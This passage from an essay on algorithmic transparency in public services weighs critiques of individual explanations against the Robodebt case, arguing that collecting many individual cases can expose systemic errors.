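Some critics think that governments and researchers pay too much attention to individual explanations. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution*, argues that telling someone why an algorithm refused her a benefit may satisfy a formal requirement but hide larger questions about the data, the vendor's interests and who controls the system. Many organizations may have helped build the system, so even a person who finds an error may not know who is responsible.

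Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) make a similar complaint in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*. They find that most AI explanations are too technical for the public, are too narrow because they cover only the model, and give people no power to change it. They call transparency meaningful only if it is technically possible, relates to people's lives and lets them act. A refusal message in South Africa would fail the last condition if the applicant had nowhere to send her evidence.

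Robodebt supports much of this criticism. The most important question was whether the government could lawfully establish debts by averaging, and answering it individually would have taken hundreds of thousands of letters. An agency can also use individual explanations to make a policy problem look like a series of personal ones. If the agency tells each recipient only that she should have updated her details, she may think the mistake is hers.

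But people often discover a faulty system through individual cases. Deanna Amato challenged one debt, and the government's concession undermined every other debt that depended on the same calculation. She could not have brought that challenge without finding out how the department had calculated her debt. This information would have been more useful, and available much sooner, if someone had been collecting it from many cases. An ombudsman or legal aid group that received 50 letters showing identical income in every fortnight would have had good reason to ask whether people's earnings were really that regular.
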